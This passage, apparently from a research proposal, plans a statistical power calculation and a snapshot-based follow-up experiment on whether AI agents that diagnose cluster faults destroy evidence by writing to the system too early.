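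This comparison needs many runs. If contamination lowers correct diagnoses from 70% to 60% for the erasable faults and has no effect on the others, an 80% chance of detecting that difference between the two kinds of fault at the usual 5% significance level requires about 680 runs for each kind in each group. That is roughly 4,100 runs across the three groups. At 90 minutes each, they would take about two and a half days on 100 clusters.

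The experiment could also find no difference because the agents in the immediate group, like those in SREGym, usually look many times before they act. The researchers should add the comparison described earlier, in which new agents diagnose the fault from copies saved just before and just after the first write. That would measure how much evidence a write destroys, even if few agents write too soon.
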